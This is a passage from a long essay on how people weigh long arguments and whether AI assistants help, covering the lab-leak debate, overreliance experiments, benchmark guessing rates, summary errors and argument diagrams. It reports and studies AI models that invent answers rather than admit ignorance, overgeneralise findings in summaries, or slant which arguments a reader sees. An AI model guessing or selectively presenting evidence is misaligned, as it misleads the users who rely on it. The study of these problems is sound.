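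The totals differed even more because people multiplied many such numbers. Miller showed a slide with about twenty steps that put the chance of a laboratory origin below one in 10<sup>25</sup>. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander later accepted that Miller had meant this only as a provocation. The slide still shows how multiplying can go wrong when one choice makes another more likely. Suppose engineers had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing an unusual furin site and a 1 in 20 chance of adding a second odd feature. Multiplying gives a 1 in 200 chance of both. But engineers who wanted to test unusual sites might well do both, and if half of those who made the first choice also made the second, the chance of both is 1 in 20.

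Without Miller's figures, the other five estimates still covered about seven orders of magnitude. Without Wilf's as well, the four from people who weren't taking part differed by a factor of 50, which is enough to turn a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) into one of about 7%.

### How the judges decided

Both judges gave probabilities along with their verdicts for Miller, but neither relied on them much. One wrote 30,000 words about what had persuaded him before offering a calculation, and said he doubted it was appropriate at all. The other reasoned intuitively, did the arithmetic separately, and was relieved when the two results agreed. He thought explicit probabilities made a person's reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective, because the person still chose the numbers by intuition.

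Alexander treated his own arithmetic the same way. His first calculation contained errors and gave a 99.999% chance of a natural origin. He planned to ignore it and keep his estimate of roughly 90%. The corrected version gave 95%, which he considered a coincidence. All three men used their overall impressions to check their calculations at least as much as the reverse.

One would expect people to behave this way if much of the weighing is implicit, but their behavior isn't evidence that their impressions were accurate. Their verdicts may have changed how strong the arguments seemed, as happened to Holyoak and Simon's participants. New evidence appeared after the debate, and each side thought it favored them.

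The written decisions do let other people look for such mistakes, but they run to about 40,000 words, so just reading them takes nearly three hours.

### Wilf's objection

Wilf accepted that he had lost the bet but did not concede that he was wrong, and Rootclaim's next analysis gave a laboratory origin an even higher probability. He admitted that Miller knew far more about the subject, but he objected to how the judges compared the two sides' numbers.

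He thinks people should almost never use ratios like 10,000 to 1 outside well-understood fields, because their reasoning may contain a mistake. His example is a DNA match that only one innocent person in a billion would produce by chance. If sample mix-ups at laboratories produce a false match once in 10,000 cases, the evidence can't be worth much more than 10,000 to 1. He applied this rule to his own estimate for the furin site. He says he could have put the chance that it arose naturally at one in a million, but he claimed a factor of only 20 or 30 (Astral Codex Ten gives both figures). Miller had not reduced his figure for the market in the same way.

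Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, argues that judges who couldn't tell which side was right ended up with "some average of the two," which rewarded the side with the more extreme numbers. For example, suppose a judge averages the two sides' ratios by multiplying them and taking the square root. On the market evidence, Miller's 10,000 and a ratio of 1 from Wilf give 100 to 1 for an animal origin. On the furin site, Miller allowed a factor of 50 for a laboratory origin and Wilf claimed 30, which gives about 39 to 1 for the laboratory. Together, these results favor an animal origin by 2.6 to 1. If Wilf had claimed his million on the furin site instead of 30, the same judge would have favored a laboratory origin by about 71 to 1.

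This is a good objection to averaging but a weaker one to the verdict. The judges deny that the numbers decided the matter. Wilf could have claimed a million, but that doesn't make a million reasonable, and Miller had argued at length that no engineer would have designed that site. Discounts for possible error can also go too far. Alexander imagines a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow. Anyone who, out of modesty, gives each a 1% chance has to conclude that the sun probably won't rise.

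An assistant that helps people compare two such cases should show each ratio before and after any allowance for error, and apply the same kind of allowance to both sides. It should also point out when the conclusion depends almost entirely on one number. Wilf himself says that the laboratory clearly wins if the market evidence is weak, so the chance that a laboratory outbreak would first appear at the market is a crux. The debaters identified it during fifteen hours of argument but didn't resolve it. In a follow-up, *COVID origins debate*, Wilf (2024) complains that Alexander apparently lacked the time to understand Rootclaim's analysis, even though Alexander had watched the entire debate and discussed it with Wilf by e-mail.

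### A verdict that nobody can mark

The debate is less useful as evidence about human judgment because no one knows the right answer. Around the same time, a group of experienced forecasters put the chance of a natural origin at 75%, and a survey of 168 scientists also favored it. Opinion has not settled since. Turley (2026) reports in *This is Going to Surprise Some People* that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's pandemic response, now thinks a laboratory leak is more likely. Weissman (2026) argues that the virus was probably already spreading before anyone caught it at the market.

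We can measure who changed their minds. Alexander went from about even to 90% for a natural origin. A prediction market on whether the virus came from a laboratory fell only from about 70% to 60%, perhaps because few of the traders watched. Wilf moved toward a laboratory origin. Alexander says he learned more from the debate than he would have from fifteen hours of his own research. This is plausible, since each side had a strong reason to find what the other had left out.

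The debaters' unequal skill makes the result harder to interpret. Miller had an answer prepared for nearly everything, and Wilf's side often didn't. That might be because Miller was right or because he had prepared better. AI debaters would remove this problem, since the same model can argue both sides. Researchers could also run the debate twenty times with different judges and see how often the verdict changed. If the verdicts split twelve to eight, no single verdict would deserve much trust.

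Alexander suggests a similar test for Rootclaim's method. Wilf could train five people to use it and have them work separately on the same hard questions. Wide disagreement would show that the method can't settle much, though agreement wouldn't prove their answers right.

### Argument maps and tables of hypotheses

People can also divide up a large case without a debate, for example by drawing a map that shows which claims support which. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a twelve-week seminar at Princeton in which students mapped philosophical arguments every week and got rapid feedback. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, the seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than other students, which puts the average seminar student ahead of about three-quarters of the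 comparison group. Graders who didn't know which course an essay came from also gave the seminar students' essays clearly better marks.

These are large effects for a university course, but the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, and students who choose such a course may be unusually keen to improve. They also got far more practice and feedback than most students, so the maps may explain only part of the improvement. Each test question is about a paragraph long, so the study supports mapping as a way to train people on small arguments. It didn't test whether a finished map helps a reader judge a large one.

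Intelligence agencies use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks where the two conflict. Because most evidence fits several explanations, the analyst favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for their first guess.

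In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on working analysts. The analysts were told how common various features were in each of four invented tribes, and had to judge which tribe a person belonged to. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from the same information. Analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. In a related study, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the method didn't reliably reduce the tendency to favor a first guess.

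The table helps people remember the evidence but doesn't show them how to combine it. For example, twelve articles that rely on one survey would fill twelve rows. An AI assistant could fix the most obvious weakness by merging those rows and filling in the likelihood ratios, but nobody seems to have tested whether people would then judge better.

Two simple calculations worked much better than the table. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. As with the judges who voted after a debate, combining separate judgments by arithmetic helped more than giving people another procedure to follow.

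### What a test of long arguments would take

The evidence that debate helps human judges is fairly encouraging for short arguments. A few minutes of debate made people about seven points more accurate on COVID-19 claims and sixteen points more accurate on unfamiliar technologies. The gains were much larger when the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't read. It is still unclear whether any of this holds for a case with two hundred connected arguments.

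The main obstacle is probably cost. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take roughly 350 verdicts in each of two groups. If each verdict took a hundred hours and judges earned what the Rootclaim judges did, the experiment would cost about $3.5 million. At the same hourly rate, ten-hour verdicts would reduce that to about $350,000, and ten hours is still long enough for people to forget things, get tired and miss connections.

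Old scares about pollutants would suit both this test and training people's judgment. One group could read a long debate between two copies of the same model, and another could read a one-page summary. The researchers should also record how often people would have been right if they had just accepted the assistant's answer, because a ten-hour debate isn't worth the time if it doesn't make people right more often than that.

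## Whether people can tell when to trust an assistant

Someone who accepts everything an assistant tells them will be right as often as the assistant is. To do better, they have to catch some of its mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers. In recent experiments, most people caught very few mistakes. People who can't catch them can still follow the advice to judge sources, by choosing an assistant that makes few mistakes. The leading models differ so much in how often they guess that this choice matters more than most users probably realize.

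### Trick questions with a chatbot at hand

Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured it with seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, where a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some work. Their first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could ask for help from a chatbot, GPT-4o, shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, with a short explanation in either case.

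| Situation | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. They were only about 1.2 times as likely to accept correct advice as wrong advice, so their acceptance was very weak evidence that the advice was right. Rejection was rare but more informative, because people were nearly three times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice.

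Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence, which they rated at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not noticeably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", when a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one task and keeps thinking about the rest. The pattern persisted in two further experiments, one that put people under time pressure and one that paid them for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Across all three experiments, the 1,372 participants accepted wrong advice 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking,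 research finds*.

These acceptance rates exaggerate the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and people who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

People also gained from having the chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time. Participants who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If people had behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, they would have benefited from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. With one that was right 95% of the time, they would have scored about 69%, but they could have scored 95% by always asking it and copying the answer. So with a very good assistant, people who behave like these participants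 lose more by not asking than by believing its mistakes. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best policy, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

### People stop saying "I don't know"

Participants could work out the answer to every puzzle in that experiment. On many real questions, though, the sensible response is to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do so when an AI offers them an answer.

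The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people write about such details online, so language models tend to make them up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got them right, but all three were wrong about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants received six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

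| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| Advice on request, no confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| Advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The table omits the groups that played for money in the last three experiments. The final row is the most relevant to everyday life, because search engines now show AI summaries that users didn't request.

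In the experiment with confidence ratings, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. People with AI got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. The drop in accuracy means that on nearly one question in five, the AI led people to miss an answer they would otherwise have remembered or guessed correctly.

Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, those with AI asked for advice less often, declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But they still gave about five wrong answers for each right one, so they would have done better to decline every question.

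Marcoccia and colleagues found that people had trouble telling a made-up answer from a real one, even when a mistake cost them money. The experiments used questions that the AI would get wrong, so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know this, and someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has a good reason to believe it about a uniform. The experiments therefore don't show how often people are misled in ordinary use, or that they are foolish to trust AI in general.

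The assistant may have to express doubt, because the user probably won't. Researchers could test whether this helps by having the AI decline half of the questions it can't answer. If people then declined those questions too, an assistant that admitted when it couldn't answer would solve much of the problem. If they guessed instead, users would need other help.

### Moral advice

On moral questions, nobody can check an adviser's record against known answers. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked whether people who change their minds after moral advice from an AI are deferring to it or responding to its reasons. They illustrate the difference with a friend who tells someone not to buy an expensive mountain bike. The buyer might defer because the friend has good judgment. Or the friend might point out that the ride to work is five flat,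 paved miles, and the buyer can see that the bike is a bad choice without trusting the friend.

Three studies used everyday dilemmas between acting selfishly and helping someone else. In the first, everyone read advice written by an AI, but some participants were told that a human philosopher had written it. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI, but the advice was equally persuasive under either label. In the second, participants first talked to a real chatbot set up to give either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice. They then read advice on new dilemmas that appeared to come from the same chatbot, and it influenced them just as much whether the earlier advice had been sensible or not.

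In the third study, some recommendations came with good reasons, some with absurd ones and some with none. Recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with none, but absurd reasons may have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply on its own and accept it if it seems good enough.

This is discouraging for the view that people should judge sources, because these participants had just seen the chatbot perform badly and didn't count that against it. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice has, but they don't help people who ignore them. An assistant's record may have to appear next to its answer, in a form that is hard to overlook.

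The evidence that people ignored the reasons is weaker. Most adults already know the reasons for helping a neighbor, so a bare recommendation may have reminded them of those reasons. Someone who accepts "you should apologize to your sister" without an explanation isn't necessarily deferring. A better test would use dilemmas with unfamiliar considerations, such as whether a town should warn residents about a chemical before the evidence is in. If a bare recommendation persuaded people as much as a good explanation in those cases, that would be much stronger evidence of deference.

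### How often assistants guess

Models also differ enormously in how readily they admit ignorance instead of answering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The firm reports the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" would be more accurate.

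| Model, autumn 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The two Gemini figures also appear in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The firm published the Claude figure in October 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the GPT-6.2 figure in November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

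Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. One guesses 4% of the time when it doesn't know, so it gives 50 correct answers and two wrong ones, and declines the other 48. When it answers, it is right 96% of the time. The other guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't know, so it gives about 30 wrong answers and declines 20, and its answers are right only 63% of the time. A user who asks either one a single question just sees a fluent reply. Judging by the film experiments, the user will rarely decline to answer after seeing the reply.

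A low guessing rate doesn't make a model knowledgeable, since a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. A knowledgeable model can also guess often. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the most accurate model then available answered 53% of the questions correctly but guessed on 88% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 41 questions in every hundred. Google's newer models have brought the guessing rate down to 4% and 11% in about a year, so a high rate is avoidable.

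These figures are hard to use, partly because they change. When Gemini 4 Argon came out, Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gave Artificial Analysis's figure as 15%. The firm's results page now lists 4%, possibly because the firm has revised the test, which has only 3,000 questions in the version described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Companies also use the same name for figures that seem to measure quite different things. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about two hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. But Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 54%. The 2% and 54% figures could both be correct, since a model can make few mistakes on ordinary questions and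 still guess on most of those it can't answer. A reader who has seen only the 2% figure will trust the model's answer to an obscure question far too much.

Even with both figures, someone asking about the town's water would need a record of how accurately the assistant has answered questions about pollutants and how often it guessed.

### Letting another AI judge the arguments

If people can't spot an assistant's mistakes, another AI system might be able to. This looks promising for questions whose answers are in published sources. In the experiment on mirror life and other unfamiliar technologies, GPT-5.2 did much better before any debate than the human judges did after one. But weighing arguments often requires a judgment that can't be looked up, such as which of two studies of the water is worth paying for.

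*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five. Four researchers assessed each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To see how far experts agree, Baig and colleagues compared the two pairs' preferences.

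The experts initially agreed only 53% of the time. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only cases where the researchers felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

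The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of those pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so its real accuracy could be close to chance. It agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that compared proposals written for different questions. This implies that it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18, which compared two answers to the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question.

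Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports a November 2026 rerun of the test, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Astra's low score fits Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the model combines very high intelligence with very low wisdom. But the test's 92 pairs are too few to show that a model is worse than chance, or to rank models that score within a few points of each other.

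The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from people's opinions, namely conference reviewers' soundness scores.

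Suppose an AI judge with 60% accuracy tells a user which of two conflicting analyses of the water is better. Its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5, the same as one of the weak arguments the user wanted to avoid reading. A verdict from an expert with 77% accuracy would have a ratio of about 3.3. So for now, people have better reason to ask an AI for specific checks, such as whether two reports share a source, than to accept its view of which case is stronger overall.

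### When a computer can check the proof

The major exception is mathematics, where people can have excellent reasons to trust an AI's argument without understanding it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The theorem is about how hard it is to calculate two quantities from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas look almost identical, and for a table with 20 rows each has more than two quintillion terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand multiplications at that size, but the new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. No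 matter how someone arranges the additions and multiplications, the number needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Both proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A dishonest debater could hide one bad step among a thousand from a human judge, who may tire or give the author the benefit of the doubt, but Lean would check them all. Passing the check is therefore extremely strong evidence that a proof is correct, regardless of how it was found or who stands to gain from it.

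People still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one they care about. If someone had defined the permanent with a minus sign by mistake, even a flawless proof would be about the wrong function. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, and many mathematicians can do it independently.

People can have good reason to trust something without understanding it, a problem theoretical computer scientists have already had to deal with. The committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules for 2027, authors and reviewers may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and name their authors,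 and nobody may submit more than five. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and by November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

A video is a fairly weak test because an AI can write the script. A few live questions would reveal more. But the rule makes sense even for a result that a computer has checked. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but someone has to understand the proof to see whether its method would work on another problem, or whether the theorem matters much.

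A proof checker could verify very little of the argument about the town's water. Software could catch a units error in a thousand-step risk assessment or rerun a survey's statistics, but it couldn't determine whether the people who collected the samples had rinsed the bottles, or how much a small loss in test scores matters. Still, an assistant should use software to check whatever it can and tell the user which parts those are, so the user can spend their time on the rest.

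### What happens to the user's own judgment

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI weakens the skills people need to check it. They draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when something goes wrong. They also warn that the decline could reinforce itself, because models trained on the reactions of less critical users may be harder to check. This is a position paper, so evidence of lasting harm has to come from other studies.

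The clearest controlled evidence is about learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their notes and textbook. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. Students who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

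So the harm depended on what the chatbot did for the student, and hints almost eliminated it. But the exam came right after the practice, so the result doesn't show how long the harm lasts. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group 68.5%.

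Both studies are about students failing to learn something properly rather than losing a skill they already had. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) reports a similar problem with writing. Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. People who don't remember their own argument will probably find it hard to defend or revise.

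The same study is better known for finding weaker connectivity between brain regions in ChatGPT users, which Mitchell and colleagues cite as a possible sign of cognitive harm. This evidence is much less convincing, because people who do less of the writing would be expected to show less of the brain activity that goes with it. The researchers followed some participants for up to four months, and former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connectivity when they wrote without it, but that group had only nine people.

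The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so another change over those months, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the decline. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the decline appeared within three months.

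These studies measured effects over periods from a few minutes to about four months, and none tested the skill of weighing arguments. Someone who asks an assistant about every controversy might slowly get worse at noticing that twelve reports share a source, or might get better at it if the assistant keeps pointing such things out. To find out, researchers could give people an assistant for three months, take it away, and test them on new controversies immediately and six months later. Half the participants should get an assistant that gives verdicts, and the other half one that asks questions and gives hints.

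An assistant could keep its users in practice at judging questions themselves by withholding its verdict on, say, one question in ten until they have given their own. When the answers later become known, it could show users how often they were right and how often it was, which would help them decide when to trust it.

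## How an assistant can select, shorten and pace arguments

Even an assistant that withholds its verdict has to decide which arguments the user sees. If the user has time for only a small part of the case, that choice may determine what they conclude, and the assistant can slant the selection badly without saying anything false.

### Two fair selections, two answers

Suppose there are only ten arguments about the town's water, all true and all independent of each other.

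| Argument | Points to | Strength | Past five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school survey found low test scores | Harm | 4 to 1 | No |
| Rats that drank the chemical learned more slowly | Harm | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| Teachers report more trouble concentrating | Harm | 1.5 to 1 | Yes |
| The chemical resembles a known nerve poison | Harm | 1.5 to 1 | No |
| Another town with the chemical has normal scores | No harm | 2 to 1 | Yes |
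| Blood tests find very little of it in children | No harm | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| Siblings born before and after it arrived score alike | No harm | 2 to 1 | No |
| Heavily exposed factory workers do well on memory tests | No harm | 1.5 to 1 | Yes |
| Children who drink bottled water score no better | No harm | 1.5 to 1 | No |
| The level is below the legal limit | No harm | 1.5 to 1 | No |

The odds from the four arguments for harm multiply to 18 to 1, and those from the six against multiply to 27 to 1. A reader who started at even odds and read all ten should think there is a 60% chance that the chemical is harmless (odds of 1.5 to 1).

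One assistant shows the two strongest arguments on each side, which sounds fair. Together, the two for harm are worth 8 to 1 and the two against are worth 4 to 1, so the reader ends up 67% sure that the chemical does harm. Another assistant shows everything from the past five years, which also sounds fair, since newer studies often improve on older ones. Those arguments are worth 3 to 1 for harm and 6 to 1 against, so the reader ends up 67% sure that the chemical is harmless.

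Neither assistant was trying to mislead anyone. An assistant that was trying to mislead could make the reader 95% sure of harm by showing only the four arguments for it, or 96% sure of the opposite by showing only the other six.

The assistant could help a little by reporting how many arguments it left out on each side. The first reader would learn that two arguments for harm and four against it were missing, and would have good reason to be less confident.

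### Summaries

At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a 2,000-word summary of the hundred thousand words takes about eight minutes to read instead of seven hours. But a summary can misstate an argument. It can also leave out some people's arguments altogether, which *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) calls inclusion bias.

The largest study of misstatement, Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts and looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals. In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. A model summarized this as showing that the drug was an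 effective and safe treatment option for these patients. The summary dropped the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety.

Twenty of 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The table shows how many more the summaries contained, first after a plain request and then after an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

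| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of the four models, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Medical experts who summarized full articles for other doctors did much better. AI summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

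The count includes changes that few readers would find misleading, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with". The models are also long out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

More recent results are better, though they measure something different. For *SciZoom* (2026), two machine-learning specialists checked 223 AI-written statements about what 50 papers had contributed. They rated 91.7% as fully supported by the paper and none as wholly unsupported. This suggests that invented claims were rare, but the result may not apply to summaries of medical findings, and an accurate list can still omit the most important item. Very short summaries seem less dependable. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that their length varied widely and that some were harder to read than the abstract they summarized.

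Overgeneralized summaries are a particular problem for someone comparing arguments, because they can make compatible findings look contradictory. Suppose one study found that a chemical harmed learning in infants and another found no such harm in adults. If the summaries become "the chemical harms learning" and "the chemical doesn't harm learning", the reader sees a contradiction and may conclude that nobody knows anything. An assistant could prevent this by always stating who was studied, where and for how long alongside each finding. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest making models report results in the past tense.

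Omissions are harder to measure, because someone must first decide what the summary should have included. Position in the text has a small effect. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than its middle or end, and clearly favored the beginning over the middle in 4% to 8% of cases. In a long debate, that would slightly help whoever spoke first. One remedy is to have the system write several summaries and keep the one that best covers each side's main points. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) tested ways of summarizing opposed political views and found that this kind of method worked best.

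### Leading with the crux

Starting with a crux helps a reader who can relate only a few things at once. An assistant could look for cruxes by removing one argument at a time and checking whether the conclusion changes.

With all ten arguments about the water, the odds are 1.5 to 1 against harm. Without the blood tests, they would be 1.33 to 1 in favor of harm, so the blood tests are a crux. The school survey is twice as strong but isn't a crux, because without it the odds against harm would rise to 6 to 1 and the conclusion would stay the same.

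But the reader who saw only the two strongest arguments on each side has a different crux, the survey. That reader puts the odds of harm at 2 to 1, and would put them at 1 to 2 if the survey turned out to be worthless. So the assistant should ask what the user believes, and why, before deciding where to start. It should also try removing whole groups of arguments that share a source, since a mistake in the source would undermine all of them.

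Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge better when an assistant leads with the crux. Researchers could reuse the old pollutant scares and show half the readers the crux first and the other half the crux last.

### Diagrams of who supports what

Readers often fail to notice which arguments overlap, but a diagram can show them. *Examining the Impact of a Reasoning Aid* (Le Leu, 2021) tested this at the University of Adelaide with 605 participants and a mock Twitter feed. Each participant rated 24 claims, such as "perfect avocados are getting harder to find", then saw six replies and could change the rating. The six replies all took the same side, split five to one, or split three to three. The replies on one side came either from several people or from one person posting repeatedly, and they made either different arguments or the same argument in different words.

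One group saw only the posts. Another saw the posts and a diagram, with an icon for each person and each post. Post icons were close together if the posts made the same argument and spread out if they made different ones. The last group saw the diagram with the text of the posts blurred.

People who saw only the posts responded mostly to how many there were. The diagram made them pay more attention to how many people were posting and how many different arguments they made. Le Leu used a statistical model to estimate how far opinions would move, on a scale of 100, in two hypothetical cases:

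| Group | Ten more posts, same people and arguments | Ten more people and ten more arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Posts only | 13.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Posts and diagram | 10.4 points | 15.2 points |
| Diagram only | 8.8 points | 15.2 points |

These estimates go well beyond the six posts that anyone saw, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The diagram added no measurable time. People spent about 50 seconds on each claim with the posts alone and 48 seconds with the posts and the diagram. However, they had first received instructions on reading the diagram and had to pass a short quiz on it.

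The diagram influenced people who saw the blurred posts, and so couldn't read a single argument, as much as it influenced people who could read them. This is a little worrying, because an assistant that drew six bad arguments as six widely spaced icons might persuade people very effectively. The claims also had no agreed answers (another was "golf is a sport"), so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

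The diagram also counted people, not their sources. A diagram for the water dispute should link each argument to the survey or measurement it relies on, though those links are much harder for software to work out than who posted what.

### Slower and shorter

An assistant could also show one argument at a time and wait for the user to ask for the next. This might help people who lose track when forty claims arrive at once. The slowed AI in the persuasion experiments was less persuasive than the unrestricted one, but the experiments didn't measure whether people judged more accurately.

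A pause helps only if people use it to think. In the Amsterdam experiment, students who spent longer deliberating about cars and apartments were no more accurate. Pausing for half a minute after each of twenty arguments would also add ten minutes. The assistant would probably do better to pause only before an argument that conflicts with an earlier one.

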